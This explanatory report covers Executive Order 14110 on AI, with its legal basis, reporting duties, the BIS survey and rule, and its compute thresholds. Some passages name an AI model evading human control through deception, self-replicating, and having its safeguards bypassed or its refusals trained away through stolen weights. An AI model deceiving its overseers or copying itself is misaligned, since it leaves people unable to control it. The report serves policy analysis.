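# Executive Order 14110 on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI: Its Provisions and Design

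## What was Executive Order 14110, and how was it put together?

Executive Order 14110 was a written instruction from President Joe Biden to the United States government on how to handle artificial intelligence (AI). Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. The full text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 specific actions in it for over 50 federal bodies in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*.

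Most of these actions told officials to do administrative work, such as writing a guideline, publishing a report, speeding up a visa process, or hiring data scientists. Only a small part put demands on private companies. Developers of the largest AI models had to tell the government what they were training, and the Commerce Department had to propose rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. The order did not require companies to get permission before building or releasing a model.

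### What an executive order can and cannot do

The Constitution never mentions executive orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them, but presidents have done so since George Washington, who asked his department heads for a "clear account" of their affairs. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order's legal force must come from a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution (the part on the presidency) or under a statute in which Congress delegated power to him. In 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because no statute or clause of the Constitution allowed it.

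Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case has guided courts ever since. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A president who wants something from private companies should therefore look for a statute that authorizes it. An ordinary executive order addresses officials in the executive branch and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), affects private citizens by changing how those officials carry out the law.

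Section 13 of Biden's order stated the order's limits in standard wording that Trump's later orders share. Agencies had to stay within existing law and the money Congress had appropriated. The order did not take away any power that the law gives to a department or its head, and it gave nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court. Section 7, for example, directed the Secretary of Agriculture to issue guidance on algorithms in benefit programs. If the Secretary had ignored this instruction, a family that lost its benefits to a faulty algorithm could not have used the order to sue.

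Richards notes that people can still challenge in court what an agency does to carry out an order, and the court can set the agency's action aside if it conflicts with a statute. A company that objected to a new reporting rule could have challenged it this way.

The other weakness of an executive order is that the next president can revoke it at once, without anyone's approval, unless Congress has written it into statute. If no one revokes it, it stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office. Richards gives the example of a notice telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required the notice in 1992, Bill Clinton dropped the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush brought it back in 2001, and Barack Obama dropped it again in 2009.

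### The technical terms

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* loosely defines AI as computer systems that work and react in ways people commonly think require intelligence. An AI model is the component that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. Developers train the model instead of writing out its behavior by hand. They run it on a very large number of examples, measure how far each output is from the right one, and adjust the numbers inside the model so that the next output is a little closer.

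Model weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers in which a large model stores what it has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them.

A foundation model is a model that its developer trains once on broad data and that people can then put to many different uses. The order's drafters aimed at a narrower class, the "dual-use foundation model", and section 3(k) sets out the conditions. The model must:

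- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (it learns by predicting parts of the data itself, such as the next word, and needs no labels from people);
- have at least tens of billions of parameters;
- work across a wide range of contexts;
- perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

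The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to try to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

It is hard to know how well a model will perform dangerous tasks before it is built, but much easier to measure the amount of arithmetic used to train it. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The order counted operations on both integers (whole numbers) and floating-point numbers, which computers store as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. The total number of operations in a training run is its training compute, and the order's main threshold was 10^26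 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

The drafters measured models by total operations and computing clusters (large groups of connected machines in one data center) by operations per second, with the threshold for clusters set at 10^20. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to do 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, because 10^20 is the cluster's theoretical maximum speed and real training runs fall short of it.

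### What came before

The order builds on earlier federal documents and cites them by name. Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, set principles for federal agencies' own use of AI and had agencies list where they used it. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022, described protections people should have when automated systems affect them, but was not legally binding. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, gave organizations a voluntary method for finding and reducing the risks of their AI systems.

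Biden's drafters gave each agency's new chief AI officer duties from the 2020 order, and they drew safeguards for the government's own AI from the Blueprint and the NIST framework. They could also cite voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023.

### Thirteen sections and eight principles

Section 1 is a statement of purpose about AI's "promise and peril". Section 2 lists eight principles for agencies to follow, and section 3 defines terms in 33 entries, from "agency" to "watermarking". Sections 4 to 11, which make up most of the order, take up the eight principles one by one, in the same sequence, and turn each into tasks.

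| Section | Principle | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI must be safe and secure | Collect reports from developers of the largest models; write testing guidance; reduce cyber, biological and synthetic-content risks |
| 5 | Promote innovation, competition and collaboration | Ease visas for AI specialists; share computing power with researchers; clarify patent and copyright questions; help small firms |
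| 6 | Support American workers | Study AI's effect on jobs; publish good practices for employers |
| 7 | Advance equity and civil rights | Address discrimination in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing |
| 8 | Protect consumers | Plan for AI in health care, transport, education and communications |
| 9 | Protect privacy and civil liberties | Examine the personal data that agencies buy; support privacy-protecting techniques |
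| 10 | Manage the government's own use of AI | Set rules for agencies' AI; appoint chief AI officers; hire technical staff |
| 11 | Lead abroad | Work with allies on standards and a common framework for AI risks |

Section 12 sets up a White House council to keep the work moving, and section 13 holds the legal limits.

The order's sections differ in length and number of requirements. Harris and Jaikaran listed 27 requirements in section 4, involving more than 30 federal bodies, and 21 in section 5. Section 9, on privacy, is about a page long. The demands on AI developers, which became the best-known part of the order, take up only a few paragraphs of section 4.

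### "Shall", "shall consider" and "are encouraged"

How much an instruction weighed depended on its verb, and the drafters used the verbs with some care.

"Shall" is a command. Under section 4.3, the Secretary of the Treasury "shall issue a public report" within 150 days on how banks and other financial institutions can manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The Secretary could decide what to put in the report but had to produce one. A "shall" can still have limits. Section 4.1(b) required the Secretary of Energy to develop a plan for AI testing tools, but to carry it out only as far as law and available money allowed.

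Some of the order's provisions required officials only to consider an action. Section 5.1(b), for example, gave the Secretary of State 120 days to "consider initiating a rulemaking" on which foreign exchange visitors must go home for two years before they can return on certain visas. A Secretary who considered the question and decided to change nothing would have complied in full. A count of the order's completed actions can therefore include tasks that had no visible effect.

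The order only requests action from independent regulatory agencies, using the phrase "are encouraged". Congress placed these regulators outside the President's usual chain of command, and section 3(a) excludes them from the definition of "agency", so the order's commands to "agencies" do not cover them. Under section 5.3, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, "is encouraged to consider, as it deems appropriate, whether to exercise" its existing powers over the AI market.

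A sentence in section 7.3 shows the difference clearly. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on tenant-screening software, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent regulator, "is encouraged to" do so. Harris and Jaikaran write that the requests to independent regulators came without deadlines. This is generally right, but this sentence sets the same 180-day deadline for both officials.

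Independent regulators hold much of the federal power over private business in consumer finance, telecommunications and competition. In those fields Biden could ask for new rules on AI, but the regulators decided whether to issue them.

### How the order reached private companies

The order addresses companies only indirectly. Where it calls for something from the private sector, it directs the Secretary of Commerce to get it and names a statute that would let the Secretary do so.

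The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for its rules on AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. The DPA is a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the President demand information from industry for the national defense. For cloud companies, the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The Secretary had to "require" reports under the DPA within 90 days, but only had to "propose regulations" under IEEPA, which left a further step before any cloud company had a duty.

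With both choices, Biden's drafters claimed that the president was acting with the authority of Congress, which is when Justice Jackson considered presidential power strongest. But naming a statute does not settle whether it authorizes everything the drafters needed it to.

IEEPA also requires a declared national emergency. The drafters relied on one that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. That emergency outlived the order, so a later president could also rely on it. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House dated 17 March 2025, Trump reported that he had revoked Biden's order but that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect".

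### Deadlines and the White House AI Council

Nearly every major task had a deadline, usually counted from the day of signing. The shortest was 30 days, which gave the Secretary of Transportation until 29 November 2023 to have an internal council start assessing what guidance the transport sector needed on AI. The longest single period was 540 days, for the National Science Foundation to set up at least four new AI research institutes on top of the 25 it already funded. Most of the more demanding safety work was due 90, 180 or 270 days after signing, between late January and late July 2024.

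Some deadlines were counted from the completion of an earlier task. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways of labelling AI-made content, then 180 days to turn the report into guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. Harris and Jaikaran calculated that this last step was due by 21 June 2025. The 540-day deadline fell in April 2025, and a security review of federal data that could help someone build weapons was due on 22 January 2025. Because these three dates fell after the next inauguration, completing the work on schedule depended on who won the election. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, two days before the earliest of them.

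Section 12 created a White House Artificial Intelligence Council to coordinate agencies and ensure the "timely implementation" of AI policy. The President's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it. The section named 28 other members, including the secretaries of the main departments, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each of whom could send a deputy. The chair could also invite others, including independent regulators. The council had no budget under Section 12 and no power to overrule a department, so its influence depended mostly on its chair's closeness to the President.

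Section 10 created a second body that is easy to confuse with the White House AI Council. The OMB director chaired this second body, which dealt only with how agencies use AI in their own programs and operations.

### From signing to revocation

The order was in force for just under fifteen months and led to one important companion document, the National Security Memorandum on AI. Section 10's rules for government AI did not cover national security systems, meaning those used for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive work, so section 4.8 called for a separate memorandum to cover them. A draft was due to Biden by 26 July 2024, and he issued the memorandum in October 2024.

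Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda by the White House's count. Federal Register (2025) lists the AI order as item (ggg), between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Order 14148's opening statement of reasons discusses diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but not AI. The October 2024 memorandum was not on the list, but Trump told his national security adviser to review every such memorandum from the Biden years and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

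Revoking the order ended Biden's instructions but did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under them, such as publishing guidance or proposing rules. Executive Order 14148 assigned the heads of two White House policy councils to review agencies' actions under all the revoked orders.

Three days later, on 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI. It includes the reason missing from the 20 January order, which is that existing AI policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" (Federal Register, 2025). Under Section 5, Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security had to immediately review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. If they found that an action stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance", the responsible agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it, as far as the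 law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions it could in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

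## Which AI developers had to report to the government, and what?

The order required reports from companies that were building, or showed an intent to build, a dual-use foundation model, and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department body that runs export controls and industrial surveys, estimated in a proposed rule that this covered between zero and 15 companies (Federal Register, 2024). BIS sent developers one mandatory survey, in January 2024. It then proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, which never became binding.

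### Which models counted

Four of the conditions in section 3(k)'s definition of a dual-use foundation model describe the general kind of model the drafters meant, and most large chatbots easily meet them.

"Trained on broad data" covers a model that learned from text and code from across the internet, but not one that learned only from chest X-rays. "Generally uses self-supervision" describes how such a model gets most of its training. Developers usually finish training a chatbot with other methods, such as having people rate its answers, but the word "generally" means this doesn't exclude it from the definition. "Applicable across a wide range of contexts" excludes specialist systems, such as a chess program, however large.

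The size condition, "at least tens of billions of parameters", is oddly loose for a legal test because it gives no exact figure. It covers a model with 70 billion parameters and excludes one with 7 billion, but it is unclear whether it covers one with 15 billion.

The last condition, on dangerous tasks, largely determines which models the definition covers. It includes models that someone could easily modify to perform well at those tasks. A developer can change a finished model's behavior with a short round of extra training, which costs far less than the original training, so a model that did badly at a dangerous task when released could still meet the condition. Section 3 does not define "high levels of performance", "serious risk" or "easily".

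The three dangers the order lists are only examples, so other serious risks could also bring a model under the definition. The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This example depends on how much further an amateur could get with the model than without it. Help that only a trained virologist could use falls outside the example, though it might still count as a serious risk under the general wording.

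The cyber example covers only models that automate both finding and exploiting software flaws, so a model that just explains well-known attacks would not fit.

The third example is evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The wording does not specify who is doing the evading, so it fits both a model that hides its actions from its operators and a person who uses a model to hide from the people overseeing them.

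The drafters did not explain why the definition covers models that have safeguards, but two reasons are plausible. First, filtering users' questions or training a model to refuse them leaves the dangerous ability in the weights. Users find ways around such safeguards, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter and train away the refusals. Second, if good safeguards had exempted a model, a company could have declared its safeguards good and reported nothing, leaving officials without the test results they needed to check the claim.

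Developers had to report models they were still planning, which could not yet be tested for these dangers, so the drafters told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for which models were covered. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The stopgap and the definition do not fit together well. Read literally, a company over the line had to report even if its model had no dangerous abilities, and a company under the line did not have to report however dangerous its model was. A model that has seen little except DNA is also an awkward match for "broad data". (Whether 10^26 was a sensible place for the line is a separate question.)

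### What they had to report

Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary to require information "on an ongoing basis", so a single report was not enough. Developers had to cover three subjects:

- their current and planned work on training such models, including how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats", such as an intruder who tampers with the data;
- who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them;
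- how the model performed in AI red-teaming (structured testing for flaws and dangerous abilities, often by people acting as adversaries), and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

The order presumably refers to both ownership and possession of weights because one company can own weights that are stored on another company's servers.

Companies, individuals and organizations also had to report the existence, location and computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. This applied even to owners who only rented out the machines and trained no models.

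The test results were supposed to follow guidance from NIST, which had until late July 2024 to write it. In the meantime, section 4.2(a) listed four subjects. A company had to hand over the results of any red-teaming it had done on:

1. whether the model made it easier for non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, acquire and use biological weapons;
2. whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
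3. whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
4. whether it could replicate itself or spread.

The list only partly matches the definition in section 3(k). It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deception, and adds self-replication, meaning that a model copies itself onto other machines.

The interim duty also covered only tests that a company "has conducted". A developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report and would still have complied. A bad result did not automatically require the company to delay or fix the model.

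### The survey and the proposed rule

The Secretary had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to put these requirements in place. BIS met the deadline by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. A survey was faster than a new regulation, which normally has to go through months of public notice and comment, and the DPA lets the government demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

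The public knows almost nothing about how companies answered the survey. Section 705(d) of the DPA forbids officials to disclose such information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. BIS confirmed in September 2024 that it had collected information through the survey, but named no companies and gave no results. Its estimate of zero to 15 companies came more than seven months after the survey went out. The wide range may mean that BIS was unsure who had crossed the thresholds, or that it did not want to reveal what it knew. It did note that the threshold for models was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

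BIS then released its proposal for a permanent reporting system on 9 September 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The official text followed on 11 September, with a month for public comments. The rule would have applied to U.S. citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under U.S. law, and anyone located in the country. It expressly included American companies' foreign branches, so a company could not have avoided reporting by moving its training run abroad. A foreign company training in its own country would not have had to report.

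Each quarter, a company would notify BIS by email of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days after BIS notified it to correct them. If BIS only wanted clarification, the company would have seven days and could ask for more time. The questions would cover the subjects in section 4.2(a). They would also cover any other information on a model's safety and reliability or on risks to national security, a category broader than anything in the order's own list.

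BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person. This is very little work for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

### One company's calendar

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and a company had decided in February to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations between 1 September and 20 December. The reporting dates come from the proposed rule, but the dates on which BIS writes to the company are made up.

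| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Sends its first notice, because the six-month window runs to 15 October and the run starts inside it |
| 31 May 2025 | Answers the questions that BIS sent on 1 May |
| 24 June 2025 | Resubmits an answer that BIS returned as incomplete on 10 June |
| 15 July 2025 | Sends a second notice; the run is still ahead |
| 15 October 2025 | Sends a third notice; the run is under way |
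| 15 January 2026 | Sends a fourth notice, for the quarter in which the run ended |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Sends seven quarterly statements that it has no such run or cluster to report |

One training run would require eleven quarterly filings over two and a half years, and BIS would send a new round of questions after each of the four notices. BIS would learn of the run four and a half months before it began, which is useful warning.

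The reporting system is weaker after training ends. A developer can test the finished model only then, and this company could release its model in January 2026, before its answers to the next set of questions were due.

Later test results might have gone unreported, because BIS described the seven closing statements in two ways. In BIS's introduction to the rule, the company would affirm that nothing had changed since its last report, so it would have to report new test results. In the regulation itself, the company would affirm only that it had no training run or cluster over the thresholds. BIS would have had to choose between the two descriptions in a final version.

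### Did the Defense Production Act allow this?

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, divides the Defense Production Act's powers into three titles. Title I lets the President make companies put government contracts first. Title III lets him pay to expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705, which BIS used. Congress let four other titles expire in 1953, including powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

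Section 705 lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person when "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, and the department delegated it to BIS.

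BIS then had to connect the AI reports to the defense industry. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to improve maneuverability and accuracy, makers of radar and satellites use them to clean up signals, and cybersecurity firms use them to catch attacks faster. BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could improve these products further, so the government needs to know how many American companies can build such models and whether it should encourage more.

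The argument also covers the other subjects of section 4.2(a). The military cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, so BIS needs to see test results. An enemy could disable or manipulate a badly protected model, so BIS needs to ask about security. Adversaries and non-state actors may use these models to develop weapons, and the defense industry has to be ready for that, so BIS needs to know which dangerous abilities developers have found.

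Critics in Congress, state governments and industry objected that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to keep the military supplied, and that Biden was instead using it to supervise a civilian technology.

At first sight, the wording of the Act seems to support the government. Section 705 applies to "any person" and lets the President judge what is appropriate. Nothing in the section limits it to wartime or to companies that sell to the Pentagon. The Act defines national defense to include homeland security and "any directly related activity", and Congress also wrote into it that the industrial base's international competitiveness affects its ability to support national defense.

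The purpose of the reports strengthens the objection. Section 705 only covers information that helps in administering the Act. The order seems to be worded with this limit in mind, since it says the reports would ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", and "continuous availability" is the language of supply. But the rest of the phrase is about safety and performance, and the heading above it is "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI". When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule, it gave a purpose that sounds much more like product safety than a study of industrial capacity. It called the reports vital for making sure that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability" and has limited risk of misuse.

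The reporting was also unusual in form. BIS normally surveys an industry at the request of a body such as the Defense Department or NASA, and asks mostly about employment, supply chains, finances and production. A recent example on Newsroom America is a November 2026 survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what holds back 3D printing in the defense industry. The AI reports, by contrast, were quarterly, had no end date, and covered whether a chatbot could help a terrorist. BIS described them as an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry. Section 705 does not rule that out, but a judge could reasonably have asked when a study becomes regulation.

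Two Supreme Court decisions would have mattered in such a case. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance. A challenger could argue that oversight of advanced AI is such a question. The government could reply that it was only asking at most 15 companies to file reports. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency. This would have hurt BIS less than most agencies, because section 705 itself gave the President discretion.

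No court ruled on the legality of these reporting requirements, but the single survey of January 2024 looks fairly safe, since Congress plainly allowed industry studies. The permanent system was more open to legal challenge. Its weakest part was the demand for biological weapons test results, because BIS needed the longest chain of reasoning to tie it to defense production.

Presidents of both parties have also stretched the Act for other purposes. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration used it to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million into 13 coal-fired power plants. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, that the Act has become a general tool of economic intervention under an "ever-expanding definition of national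 defense". These cases are of limited help to defenders of Biden's order, because they involve spending under Title III and the Act's definition of national defense names energy production but not AI.

### What became of the rule and the Act

BIS never finalized the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule is not binding, and this one relied on Biden's order for its legal authority and most of its content.

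The legal authority for the reporting requirement remained after the order ended. It comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress enacted, and the Congressional Research Service still treated Obama's 2012 delegation of that authority as current in August 2026. BIS could therefore survey AI developers again without a new law, as long as the DPA stays in force.

That is less certain than it used to be. Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and it lapsed from October to November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that do not expire, and section 705 is not one of them. Congress revived the Act until 30 January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September. A stopgap law then moved the date to 11 December 2026, according to the draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's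 *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, after the Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for H.R. 7688, a bill that would extend the Act until 30 September 2031, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If Congress doesn't extend the Act before it expires in December, BIS will lose the power it used to survey AI developers in 2024.

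## Did a threshold of 10^26 operations pick out the right models?

Training compute was a poor guide to which AI models were the most capable, let alone the most dangerous. In 2025 one leading model probably stayed below 10^26 operations, while another far exceeded that without being clearly better. The threshold was better suited to the more modest task of identifying the few companies that officials should question.

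### The three figures

Section 4.2(b) of the White House order set three interim figures. The reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines stood in a single data center and had network links faster than 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second.

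The Secretary of Commerce could change all three after consulting the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and had to update them "as needed on a regular basis".

### What it takes to reach them

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to get the model's output, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. A model with one trillion (10^12) parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 operations per token and crosses the threshold after 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, an AI research nonprofit, estimates that training the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a bit over a third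 of the threshold.

During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a cluster runs at perhaps 40% of its theoretical maximum. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would actually perform 4 × 10^19, and would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days, instead of the 11.5 days it would take at full speed.

The number of chips in such a cluster depends on the chip model and the numerical precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's H100, the standard reference chip for AI computing, does 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 of them reach 10^20 operations per second. With 16-bit numbers the H100 is half as fast, so about 101,000 are needed. Nvidia's newer B200 does roughly 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so about 22,000 are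 enough.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $69 million. He assumed H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their maximum speed, rented at $2 per chip per hour. The estimate covers only the chips for one successful run, not salaries or failed experiments.

Computing clusters have since become more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, roughly 14 times the cluster threshold. Running at 40% of its maximum, the data center could do 10^26 operations in a little over two days.

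Journalists sometimes confused the total operations used to train a model with the speed of a cluster. Both CIO Dive and KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A machine that fast would be a million times as fast as the order's threshold for clusters.

### What counts as an operation

A legal threshold based on operations needs rules for counting them, and the order had almost none. BIS tried to supply these rules in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register.

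AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. BIS would have counted this as two operations, in line with industry convention. If companies had been free to count it as one, they could have trained a model twice as large before having to report it.

BIS also told cluster owners to leave out "sparsity" when calculating a cluster's speed. Chip makers often advertise a speed that assumes half of the numbers in certain calculations are zeros, which the chip can skip. This doubles the H100's rated speed to 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second, but Clark points out that the shortcut is generally of no use in training. Counting it would have extended the reporting requirement to clusters half the size.

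For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center. It didn't explain either change. Dropping the single-site condition would have prevented a company from avoiding the reporting requirement by splitting a cluster between two neighboring buildings. But BIS didn't specify the numerical precision at which to count operations, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been above the threshold at 8-bit precision and below it at 16-bit.

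The proposed BIS rule's definition of training covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the order's threshold. But the proposed rule applied to a "training run" above 10^26, and neither run is that large by itself. BIS did not explain whether to add the two runs together.

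In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count because it usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main training run, and because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times, which makes the total impractical to track. By contrast, under a recital (explanatory note) in the European Union's AI Act, the count includes compute for everything a developer does to improve a model before release, even generating artificial training data.

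### Where the figures came from

The order gives no reason for any of its figures. The best explanation of the 10^26 threshold comes from a briefing officials held before the signing. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attended the briefing. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that an official said the threshold was meant to exclude all current models but probably include the next generation. A senior official told CIO Dive much the same.

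The drafters seem to have started from the largest known model, OpenAI's GPT-4, and added a margin. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary, which is fair in that nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26. The order's threshold for computing clusters does fit its threshold for models, since a cluster of that size can train a threshold-size model in about a month.

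The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, low enough to include GPT-4. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The EU therefore put heavier duties on more companies than the order did. The Act is also more flexible about which models it covers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says the Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, and Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a model can also receive the systemic-risk label on other grounds, such as benchmark results.

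### A first filter

The argument for counting compute begins with scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers train it with more compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and some capabilities, such as hacking, are dangerous if misused. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imprecise, and call compute a "crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

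Defenders of the compute threshold point mainly to its practical advantages. A company can estimate a model's compute before training it, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. The calculation takes little work, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the company's secrets. Training with more compute also costs more, so the threshold spares small developers. A company could avoid reporting by training with less compute, but it would usually end up with a weaker model.

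They conclude from this that officials should use compute only to choose which models to look at first, and should base what a developer must do about a model's risks on tests of the model itself. The order mostly used compute this way, since crossing the threshold triggered only reporting requirements.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is much more critical of compute thresholds. Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and keeps changing, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also found it striking that no deployed model met the order's criteria in July 2024, which suggested to her that the drafters cared more about unforeseen future dangers than about the harms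 of models already in use.

That last point describes a deliberate choice, because officials had said from the start that they were aiming at the next generation of models. Her doubts about prediction are harder to answer. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role thresholds play in actual regulation, but even a threshold used only as a first filter fails if the models that matter fall below it.

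The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised that worry with BIS. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Omaar warned that the thresholds might miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects, because many contributors to such projects work informally or across borders and would struggle to track ownership and security measures. The complaint about open-source projects is weak, since reaching the threshold costs around $69 million and BIS expected to cover only well-resourced technology companies. The complaint about missed models has held up much better.

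### How smaller models caught up

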